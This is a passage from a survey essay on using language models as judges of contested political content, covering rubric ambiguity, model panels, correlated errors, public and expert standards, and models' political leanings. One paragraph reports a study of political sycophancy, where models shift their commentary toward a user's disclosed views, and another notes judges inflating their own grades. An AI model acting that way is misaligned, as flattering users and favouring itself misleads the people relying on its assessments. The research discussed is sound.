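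Many judges, however, including those in the encyclopedia study, return only a label, such as "biased" or "neutral". The model has then already applied a standard for how much evidence is enough, and the operator cannot undo it. The argument from the consequences of error therefore applies to the choice of the model itself.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that the difficulties with his own view "may be fatal" to it, but he did not think they would vindicate Rudner's. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion on other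 grounds, including that science advisers have to report their results to policymakers in a particular form. Her point applies well to LLM judges, because someone has to decide whether they report a number, one of five labels, or a yes or no.

A harder problem for Jeffrey's reply is specifying what the probability refers to. Under a rule against posting home addresses, it is the probability that a post contains one, which an operator can check. Under a rule against "hateful" posts, informed people may still disagree after checking all the facts. Guerdan and colleagues use the share of a group of raters who would choose each label, which has a clear meaning only after someone has picked the group. A score of 0.5 may mean that half of the raters read "hateful" more broadly than the other half, or that the judge has too little evidence about a fact, and more evidence would help only in the second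 case.

### Words that the rubric leaves open

The second argument concerns the interpretation of the rubric, so it would apply even if judges never made a factual mistake.

1. Rubrics for contested content depend on words such as "hateful", "neutral" and "misleading", which have more than one reasonable reading.
2. When neither the text nor the rubric settles which reading to apply, applying one of them gives priority to some values over others.
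3. A judge must apply some reading in order to return a label, and judges differ in the readings they apply.
4. Choosing a judge is therefore also a choice between values.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make this argument most fully. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies just one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle the question. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and its staff asked ChatGPT about the books instead of reading each one. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that.

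They describe nine risks of ambiguity collapse. Besides normative smuggling, these five matter most for judges:

- Displacement of interpretive authority: the power to settle a word's meaning moves from people who must answer for their reading, such as courts and editors, to the companies that build and deploy models.
- Deliberative closure: people stop weighing the possible meanings themselves.
- Epistemic narrowing: users no longer see the other readings, or learn that a case was borderline.
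- Interpretive lock-in: an early reading becomes the default, for example when researchers treat a model's "toxic" labels as the correct answers in a later test.
- Monoculture: all models read the word the same way, and other readings gradually disappear.

The most important risk here is normative smuggling, in which the model's criterion replaces the user's without the user noticing. Suppose a manager asks a model which applicant is "most qualified". The model may give weight to individual productivity when the manager would have cared more about teamwork, so the manager gets the wrong person. The manager may also believe that the model has measured something, and not realize there was a choice to make. An operator who asks a model to judge whether content is "neutral" faces both risks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give OpenAI's political-bias rubric as an example, because it relies on terms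 such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which political traditions understand differently.

Human markers also have to interpret vague words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that one model may apply its reading to an enormous number of cases, that people tend to treat its output as the final answer, and that decisions by courts and similar institutions have named authors and can be appealed. The last difference seems the most important, but a platform could remove much of it by publishing its judge's reasons and hearing appeals. Their paper is conceptual, and its examples make the risks credible but don't show how often they occur.

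The second premise holds only when the rubric and its writers have left the question open. If a platform's policy team meant "attacks on people" to exclude criticism of religious doctrine, that fact settles the right reading, and a judge that removes "Catholicism is a fraud" has made an error. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports a clear case, in which models blocked some users' requests because the requests mentioned harmful procedures. The researchers acknowledge that many real platforms might reasonably do the same, but they counted the blocks as errors because their written criterion did not cover such requests. The models seem to have applied a standard from outside the rubric, which could be detected because the rubric was clear.

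Another criterion in the same study shows where this stops working. Under it, content is unsafe if sensitive expressions are "explicit, repeated, severe, or dominant" and safe if they are "mild" or "incidental". No fact about a post determines when mild becomes severe, and the criterion's writers probably had no exact point in mind. The argument is convincing for such cases, which nobody had decided before the judge did.

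He and colleagues, whose judges often disagreed about Anthropic's principles, treat such disagreement mainly as inconsistency that better rules and fixed methods of interpretation can reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the disagreement often reflects moral positions that reasonable people hold. An operator can combine the two views by using disagreement between judges to find the open questions, then answering them in the rubric, where critics can see the answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves describe a moderation pipeline in which a model checks each post against several paraphrases of one policy, and the system sends the post to the policy's writers if the verdicts differ.

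Operators can also object that they never made a decision about values. They usually pick a model because it is cheap, fast or already under contract. If it happens to protect religions from criticism, they can call that an unintended side effect rather than a decision.

This may well describe what the operator was thinking, but whether a choice is a value decision depends on how it could be justified, not on what the operator had in mind. Rudner warned that scientists who ignore their value decisions still make them, only "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". The operator's intentions matter more for blame. Douglas holds scientists responsible for the consequences of error that they can foresee, though she accepts that foresight is difficult in some cases. By that standard, a gardening forum that has never had a religious post bears little blame for how its judge treats one, but a large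 platform could foresee the result if its own trial showed two judges disagreeing about such posts.

### Choosing the judge that agrees with most people

Operators who do want to choose carefully often compare each candidate's verdicts with those of human raters and keep the one that agrees best. Critics argue that this method has a value decision built into it:

1. The operator combines the raters' verdicts into one correct answer per text, usually an average or a majority vote.
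2. When raters disagree because they read the rubric differently, a judge that shares the minority's reading loses points for it.
3. Preferring the majority's reading to another reasonable one is a value decision.
4. So an operator who keeps the judge that agrees best with the raters has made a value decision, perhaps without noticing it.

The best illustration is a study of law essays rather than political content. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Every grader received the same question, model answer, candidate's answer and official grading regulation.

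Three of the 15 answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The regulation does not specify which category applies when a citation is missing. Examiner A considered the omission decisive and gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2. Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8 because the candidates had argued the section's substance without naming it. On the other 12 answers, the three examiners agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, close to the 0.79 that three leading models reached.

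None of the 26 models reproduced A's reading. Across the three disputed answers, 22 models averaged 5 or more, which the researchers count as in or near the majority's range, and 16 of those averaged between 6 and 8. Three models fell between the two readings. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came closest to A, scoring two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but the third 5.5. More capable models were no closer to A. The researchers conclude that a benchmark that selects its judge by agreement with a human panel will inherit the majority's reading "by construction".

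Averaging raters' scores penalises the minority reading most, but it can also reward a compromise that none of the raters would defend. On the three disputed answers, examiners A, B and C gave average scores of about 1.3, 6.7 and 7.2, so the panel's average was 5.1. If that average is the target, a judge that graded like A would miss it by about 3.7 points, while judges that graded like B and C would miss it by 1.6 and 2.1. A judge that gave every disputed answer a 5 would match the target almost perfectly, although no examiner thought that any of them deserved a 5.

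The study supports the third argument less directly than its conclusion suggests. Selecting a judge could not have discarded A's reading, because none of the candidate models held it. There were also only three examiners, so a fourth who agreed with A would have turned the majority into a tie. The study does show that a large and varied set of models can miss a reading that a qualified expert applies consistently. Three disputed answers about company law are not enough to show whether the same happens with political texts.

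A defender of the technical view can rightly say that majority votes remove noise when raters disagree because someone was tired or careless. But Guerdan and colleagues separate such lapses from real differences in how people read the task, and from the effect of forcing raters to pick one answer when they find two reasonable. Suppose people who could accept either label usually pick "not toxic", while a judge that also accepts either label usually picks "toxic". The usual test will count many disagreements between them, and may prefer a judge that accepts only one label but picks the same one as the people.

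In an experiment with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several acceptable answers. This figure comes from the first version of a paper later published as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The researchers propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. This helps the operator understand the disagreement much better, but the operator must still decide what to do with a comment that 30% of people consider toxic.

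### When two judges give the same verdicts

Choosing between two judges does not seem to be a value decision if they would return the same verdict on every text they will ever see. The operator may as well take the cheaper one. Those who hold the value view should accept this, since their arguments all depend on some difference between the judges.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that complete agreement between judges might be more troubling than disagreement, because it would create the illusion that a contested word has only one correct reading. This is a fair objection to letting any of these judges settle the word's meaning, or to the rubric that leaves it open, but it gives no reason to prefer one judge to another. In the Thai exam, replacing Claude 4.6 Opus with GPT-5.4 Pro would not have changed the score of any disputed answer, because the two models gave identical marks on all three.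 Replacing either model with Examiner A would have lowered each of those scores by at least 3.5 points. The choice that mattered there was between a model and a particular human examiner, or between the examiners themselves.

In practice, operators know only that two judges agreed on a test set, and most test sets consist largely of easy texts. Two judges can agree on 97% of posts and still treat the borderline 3% in opposite ways. An operator who wants to know whether the choice of judge matters should therefore compare the judges on texts that divided the human raters and report that result separately.

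## The view that no single model should decide

Other researchers think that no single model should decide, whether choosing that model is a technical decision or a value decision. Some would share the decision among several models, or base it on the views of the public or of experts. Others want people to decide contested cases, with models only assisting.

### Panels of models

A panel combines several judges by averaging their scores, taking a vote or comparing their verdicts. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when most evaluations relied on one large model, usually GPT-4. A single judge's biases, including any self-preference, can affect every verdict, and the researchers hoped that models from different companies would have different biases. Their panel consisted of three small models: Command R from Cohere (where the researchers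 worked), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. They combined the models' judgments by vote on right-or-wrong questions and by averaging scores on five-point scales.

The panel agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions, with Cohen's kappa of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. It cost a seventh or an eighth as much to run. The panel also reduced the effect of self-preference. In one test, each model's grade was most inflated when it judged itself, and the panel's grades deviated less from the human ones than any single judge's did.

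This is weak evidence about political content because the judges only had to check whether an answer contained the reference answer. Haiku alone did as well as the panel on one set of questions, and GPT-4 made up much of its deficit on another once the researchers told it not to "overthink".

Researchers have since used panels in political tests. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined how well Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain the positions that parties took in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The researchers gave the models a passage about a party's position, but sometimes removed it, made it vague or paired it with a contradictory one. Three smaller models from other families graded the responses, so no judge could favour a model from its own family.

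The three judges in *Polistemics* answer only yes-or-no questions about what a response does, such as whether it expresses doubt, and at least two must agree. Written rules then turn the answers into passes and fails. Doubt counts against a response when the evidence is clear, but not when it is vague. The rules therefore set how much doubt is appropriate, and critics can read them. The judges still make other decisions, such as whether a response softens a party's rhetoric. People could reasonably disagree about whether changing "a flood of migrants" to "high immigration" softens the phrase or just summarises it.

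A majority vote doesn't show how close the vote was, which is information Dussert (2026) wants to use. *Who judges the judges?* presents GOVLLM, open-source software that monitors whether a company's chatbot complies with European rules on matters such as data protection and AI. Several models score each response, and if their scores differ by more than a set amount, a person decides. Dussert treats the disagreement as a sign that the rule has a grey zone.

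This seems a sensible use of a panel for contested content, but Dussert leaves testing it to future work. The paper does test four small judges on 49 annotated cases, and they matched the annotations only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Some disagreements between such judges would therefore come from the prompt or from mistakes, and people would spend time on cases that are not grey.

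### What averaging removes

Suppose several judges score how slanted a text is, and each judge's error has two parts. One part, b, is the same for every judge, such as a shared leaning. The other part differs from judge to judge, averages zero and has variance s². If these separate errors are independent, averaging k judges leaves b untouched and divides the variance by k:

expected squared error = b² + s²/k

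With b = 1 and s² = 4, the expected squared error is 5 for one judge, 2 for the average of four judges, and 1.04 for the average of a hundred. Adding more judges cannot bring the error below 1. A panel therefore helps a lot when its members lean in different directions, and much less when they lean the same way, as most current models seem to. Likewise, averaging the scores of five overly strict judges gives an overly strict score.

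The formula is also too optimistic, because judges often make the same mistakes on the same texts. If ρ is the average correlation between their separate errors, k judges are worth only this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, four judges count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent judges. In the example above, their expected squared error would be 3.8 instead of 2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would count as only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent judges.

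Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, an operator could not have known which model was best without having the correct answers.

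Combining models from different companies did little to solve the problem of shared errors. The two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and errors were only slightly more similar within model families than between them.

Kohli's figures also allow a rough test of Dussert's idea. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts, about 29, were wrong. They disagreed on the other 681, where the majority was wrong about 251 times. Sending every disagreement to a person would have exposed nine out of ten errors, but people would have had to review two thirds of the items, and the 29 unanimous errors would have gone unnoticed. The workload would probably be lighter in an ordinary feed, because a third of Kohli's items came from those that divided people most.

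Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, studied material closer to contested content. They had 32 judges label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, and compared the judges' split with that of at least 50 people. If 30% of the people consider a comment toxic, a panel matches them perfectly when 30% of its judges do too. By this measure, all 32 judges together did about as well as 1.5 people picked at random.

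This result is less serious than it sounds, partly because the study measures leaning relative to the views of the group from which the people were randomly picked, so those people cannot have a shared leaning. A panel can also misjudge how people's views split and still identify the majority view. But a platform that wants to know how contested a comment is needs the split, and 32 models estimated it less well than two people would have.

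On three language tasks like Kohli's, Li and colleagues also separated the panel's constant error from the errors that varied between items. The constant part, which corresponds to b², made up at most 11% of the squared error. Most of the rest came from mistakes the judges shared on particular items, which an operator could not correct by shifting every score by the same amount. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

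### Panels and people on political texts

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) told 13 models about a user's political identity, opinion or both, and measured how far the models' comments on a policy dispute shifted left or right. A panel of three open models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, scored each response from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers averaged the three scores.

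The judges agreed closely about responses to users who had disclosed nothing, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less about how far the responses moved when a user disclosed both identity and opinion, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.76. On 100 responses that people also scored, the panel's scores had a correlation of 0.626 with theirs. That is high enough to detect a large average shift over hundreds of responses, but too low to trust the panel's score for any single response.

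Measuring shifts removes a leaning that all the judges share, which adding judges cannot do. If every judge places every response one point too far left, the error disappears when the researchers subtract one score from another. This works only if the leaning is the same in every condition, which Fu and colleagues assume. It also does not help a platform that has to label a single post, because there is no second score to subtract.

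Panels have brought only modest gains in other fields too. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* studied AI answers about health and found that no single model matched the human evaluators on every criterion, and that the best panels were only slightly better. GPT-5 scored much more harshly than the human evaluators, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently. The average of these two might be close to the human scores, but a panel of several lenient models would still be too lenient.

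### Asking the public or experts

Another way to share the decision is to choose explicitly whose verdict a judge should reproduce. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, describes an early system that learns from past ratings how each rater tends to label comments. The operator then specifies a jury, for instance one in which half the members belong to the group that a comment targets, and the system predicts how those jurors would vote. The operator still decides whose views count, but does so openly and can see how a different jury would change the result. The weakness is that the jurors never read the comment, so if the system predicts their votes badly, it attributes to a group a verdict that the group would reject.

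*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes surveying real people from each side of a debate. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, calls his standard "maximum equal approval". An answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of each side thinks it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible.

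Suppose 90% of a carbon tax's supporters and 50% of its opponents approve of one answer, while 68% of each side approve of another. The first answer has the higher average, 70%, but the second wins because both sides reach 68%. Opponents can approve of an answer without agreeing with all of it, since they are judging only whether it represents their view fairly. Stray also considered requiring that AI change nobody's mind, but a model built to that standard would have to hide good arguments or even lie.

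In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall asked Democrats and Republicans to rate the political slant of language models. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans compare pairs of answers, which produced 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all of the models as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

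In *AI's Political Architecture*, a Free Systems newsletter post, Hall uses this work to argue that AI companies should not grade their own models. He says that models' grades of political slant often differ from how Americans see the same text, though he doesn't say how often. He adds that the public would distrust self-grading even if it were accurate. The second argument is probably stronger, because it would still hold if the models improved. But the survey measures perceived slant, which is not quite the same as unfair treatment. A reader used to one side's vocabulary may read neutral wording as hostile.

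Forum AI, co-founded by Meta's former head of news, Campbell Brown, relies on experts instead. According to Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, its staff interview experts about how they would assess answers to difficult political questions and turn the interviews into criteria. The experts test the criteria on real answers, and the company revises the criteria until the experts grade consistently. It then calibrates LLM judges to the experts' verdicts and reasoning, and refers the hardest cases to a bipartisan panel and its own leadership. When experts disagree, the judges aim for the "central tendency" of their views, so they could fail to reflect a well-argued minority reading like Examiner A's in the Thai bar exam study.

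Forum AI also has a commercial interest in outside evaluation. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company charges a monthly fee and offers AI companies data for training their models. It raised $3 million, some of it from the venture fund of the AI search company Perplexity. It pays some of its experts and has given others equity. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* calls for evaluators independent of AI companies and governments, and discloses that its author, Hall, advises Forum AI. These interests don't make the company's verdicts wrong, but an evaluator that sells to the companies it grades has a reason not to upset them, so outsiders need to see how closely its judges match its experts.

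### Leaving the verdict to people

In most of these proposals, a model still applies the standard to each text, and some researchers object to that too. Germani and Spitale (2025) tested whether naming a text's supposed source changes how models assess it. They conclude that models should assist human judgement rather than replace it.

The most developed version of this view is in Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. It can be put in four steps:

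1. Judging a contested case means applying standards to evidence.
2. Models may instead reproduce associations between words and verdicts.
3. A model can therefore agree with experts without having judged anything.
4. So agreement with experts is not enough to justify handing a model the decision.

The evidence comes from a test in which six models rated the reliability of 2,286 news sites. The researchers compared these ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts check criteria such as corrections policies and transparency about ownership. The models saw text from each homepage but no definition of reliability, yet they recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well with only the web address, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.86 with the homepage text, on a measure where 1 is perfect. It had evidently learned a good deal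 about these sites in training, and its ratings may have reflected their reputations rather than the content of their pages.

Loru and colleagues call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification. One of them wrote in Scientific American that "where a human judges, a model correlates."

A platform that only wants correct verdicts can ignore how a model reaches them in familiar cases, but not when the usual associations mislead. The models wrongly classified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers suspect that the models confused legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar language. Someone who checked the outlets' corrections policies would be less likely to make this mistake.

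However, people don't necessarily check. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, non-experts and Gemini agents both chose criteria, retrieved pages and justified a verdict. The people's ratings barely matched NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the unreliable sites but wrongly flagged far too many reliable ones, and they rejected 80% of the sites that people had rated reliable. If NewsGuard's ratings are right, the experiment supports giving the decision to trained experts, but not to just anyone.

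Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue for human verdicts on grounds of accountability, which is probably the better argument. It would still apply if models became more accurate than experts, but it requires reviewers to make the decision themselves rather than approve whatever the model suggests.

### The costs of sharing the decision

Somebody has to pick the panel, and Verga and colleagues left the method of selection to future work. In a panel of three that decides by majority vote, replacing one member can reverse the verdict on every text that divides the other two, and those texts are likely to be the contested ones.

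Somebody also has to choose which public to survey. American respondents are a natural choice for American politics, but people in other countries use the same models. Maximum equal approval also requires a list of sides, which is easier to draw up for two parties than for the seven German and eight Dutch ones in *Polistemics*. Because the rule compares percentages within each side, a side with 5% of the population counts as much as one with 95%. That protects minorities, but it also lets a small, demanding group rule out answers that nearly everyone else considers fair.

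Well-established facts are a harder problem for equal approval. Suppose an answer states plainly that vaccines do not cause autism, and 95% of the people who accept this approve of the answer, but only 15% of those who reject it do. A vaguer answer about "an ongoing debate" gets 50% approval from each side, so equal approval favors it. Stray holds that better facts and arguments should persuade people, and describes equal approval as a default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge. He could therefore exclude the vaccine question, but then somebody must decide which questions to exclude.

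Hall similarly wants models to say so when the evidence for an answer is overwhelming. In 2024, Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, which he considers an example of how neutrality at all costs fails. But he admits that it is "enormously difficult" to decide when a question is settled.

The last drawback is the amount of human labour required. Forum AI says that the leading models receive millions of politically sensitive queries a day, in dozens of languages. If a platform has 10 million posts a day and its two judges disagree on 3% of them, reviewing the disagreements at one minute per post takes 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. Some large platforms could pay for that, but a minute leaves little time for the careful reasoning that is supposed to set people apart from models. Reviewing a random sample is much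 cheaper and would show how often the judges are wrong, but the models would still decide most individual cases.

### Four points of dispute

The technical view, the value view and the proposals to share or withhold the decision part ways on four points:

1. Whether judges differ mainly in leaning or in strictness. Moving a threshold can often correct a difference in strictness, while a mixed panel can balance opposite leanings. If the models share a leaning, the operator needs a comparison with something outside the panel, such as ratings by users of both parties.

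2. How much a written rule can settle. *Polistemics* shows how far a careful design can go, as defenders of the technical view would expect. But the more vagueness survives a rewrite, the stronger the case for sending disputed texts to people.

3. Whether a contested question has a correct answer. The pooling formula assumes one, because b is the distance from it. Hall denies that contested political issues have an objectively correct answer. If he is right, b measures only the distance from whichever group the operator has chosen as the standard, and a panel that comes closer to that group is more representative of it but not more accurate.

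4. Who may choose the judge. On the technical view, any operator may, as long as it publishes the rubric and the error rates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues want the power to interpret contested words to stay with people who must answer for their reading. Stray would give each side of a debate an equal say, Forum AI relies on experts, and Germani and Spitale would not let any model have the final word.

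## Political and moral leanings of the models used as judges

A panel cannot average out a leaning that all its members share, so an operator who relies on a panel needs to know whether current models lean the same way. Most of the evidence concerns stance, meaning the political or moral position a model expresses when it writes an essay or answers a question. There is less evidence on whether a model with a strong stance also gives slanted verdicts as a judge.

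### What models write about politics

Early tests gave models multiple-choice political questionnaires, which hardly resemble what people ask a chatbot. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead combined each of 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", with each of 212 political issues, all drawn from people's conversations with chatbots. Eight models from 2024 each responded five times to 1,000 of the templates on every issue. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the eight, then labelled each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con".

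Even when the request named an issue neutrally, each model's responses had the same label at least half of the time on more than 70% of the issues. Sometimes that label was "neutral", as it was for nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's responses about the ethics of abortion. But GPT-4o-mini consistently argued for gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, issues on which Americans disagree. The models' responses were also very similar, with the clearest exceptions on issues involving China. Alibaba's Qwen often wrote neutrally about Chinese internet restrictions, which the other models criticised.

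For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American volunteers who had voted on iSideWith, a website about political issues. They placed voters and models on a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). On average, the models were about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters, and were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

These distances show how closely the essays match each party's opinions, not how far the models are from balance. A model that wrote only balanced essays would score 0 on every issue, so it would be closer to the party whose voters were more evenly split. On same-sex marriage, where Democrats score +0.96 and Republicans −0.24, it would be closer to the Republicans. On the death penalty, where Democrats score −0.04, it would match the Democrats almost exactly. The actual models took sides on both issues. They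 scored above +0.9 on same-sex marriage and about −0.5 on the death penalty, where they were well to the left of the average Democrat.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, rather than asking the models about issues. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people who stood for equality, inclusion and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to advocates of national sovereignty. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more highly than Chinese models prompted in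 Chinese did, although this comparison changes the language as well as the model.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that "the choice of LLM is not value-neutral" and that users should consider a model's ideology alongside its cost and factual accuracy. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the study later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The study's title is stronger than its evidence, because the researchers did not try to identify what caused the differences between models. They also found that the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, which fits badly with the idea that a model simply inherits its owner's politics. The method may also hide part of a leaning, because each model graded itself. A model that treats praise of a dissident as fact might label its own praise "neutral".

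The Washington Post also found a left lean when it tested chatbots on political questions in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave exclusively left-leaning answers 43% of the time and presented both sides in the other 57%. xAI's Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its model, Arya, on Christian values and conservative principles, yet Arya made a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

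The Post's test differs from the one on which Anthropic reported 95% for the even-handedness of Opus 4.7. Anthropic compares the help each side gets, while the Post looked at which side's arguments a model brings up in its answer. A model could do very well on Anthropic's test and poorly on the Post's, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

Political pressure seems to have had little effect on chatbots so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with political quizzes and reports that, apart from Grok, they had changed little in response to the shift in Washington's politics.

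### The same model as voter, legislator and justice

Judging means applying criteria to a case, so having models decide cases should be more informative than giving them a quiz. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 40 models 1,749 US Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026 and told them to rule as a justice would. They then used a statistical model to place the language models and the real justices on one line, with those who tend to vote together placed close to each other.

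Every model was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderately conservative justices. Still, most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees about equally often, partly because the court decides many cases unanimously or nearly so. The models furthest to the left were mostly small and old. One of them, Llama 3.2 1B, tended to change its answers when the researchers changed the order of the options, so its position may reflect unreliable answers as much as political leaning.

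Aldahoul and colleagues also asked models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, and to answer 46 policy questions as ordinary voters. On the voter questions, every model was on the Democratic side. Even the most conservative ones, which included Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were more liberal than the average woman in the survey. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending and climate, but between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on guns, immigration and taxes. Mistral Large was liberal on abortion and strongly conservative on policing.

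Some models' political positions changed greatly with the role they were given. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most liberal as a voter, further left than the average strong Democrat. As a justice it was among the models nearest the centre, and as a member of Congress it was among the most conservative. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 120B was also far to the left as a voter and near the centre as a justice. The three scales have different reference groups, so their centres are not equivalent, but this cannot explain why a model's rank among the other models changed so much. An operator who chose GLM 5 Turbo for its moderate rulings would be choosing one of the most liberal models on the survey. Aldahoul and colleagues say that a model has patterns of answers that depend on its role and instructions, rather than a single ideology.

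### Where the leanings come from

Developers first pretrain a "base model" to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then post-train it to be an assistant, using example answers and people's preferences between answers. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the voter questions to the base and post-trained versions of three models. On the 2022 questions, two of the base models were near the political centre and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, was already on the Democratic side. Post-training moved all three to the left, close to the average strong Democrat. The shifts were 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart.

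Reward models, which developers often use in post-training, are judges by construction. A reward model reads a request and an answer and returns a score. To train one, developers show it pairs of answers and which of the two people preferred. They adjust its scores r until they predict these choices as well as possible, usually with this formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

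If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%. The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often. In the idealised version of this training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly the scores count. Suppose an assistant is initially equally likely to give a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the reward model scores the left-leaning one a point higher. With β = 1, the assistant gives the left-leaning answer 73% of the time, and with β = 3, 95% of the time. A slight preference in the reward model can therefore become a strong one in the assistant, which another company may later use as a judge.

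In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The people whose preferences were used to train those models might have caused this, so the researchers trained new reward models on true and false statements instead. They used base models of three sizes and four sets of statements, about science, everyday facts and entries in Wikipedia, after removing the few items with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the new model still scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was usually bigger for larger models.

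The cause of the reward models' left lean is unknown. The left-leaning statements may have been true more often, which may account for some of the gap on climate change, where scientific findings support one side's factual claims. This explains little about labour unions, where the models also favoured the left but much of the disagreement is about values. On taxes, the models favoured the right. Fulay and colleagues checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared superficial features, such as fewer negations, and found that this could explain the result for only one of the four datasets. The models were also small by today's standards, and the statements written by GPT-3.5 may have been more fluent when they argued for the left.

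Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced a different set of values to the base model. They tested ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma, with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models score answers rather than write them, so the researchers had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with "agency", or individual achievement (such as "success"), and with "communion", or relationships (such as "love").

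The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words.

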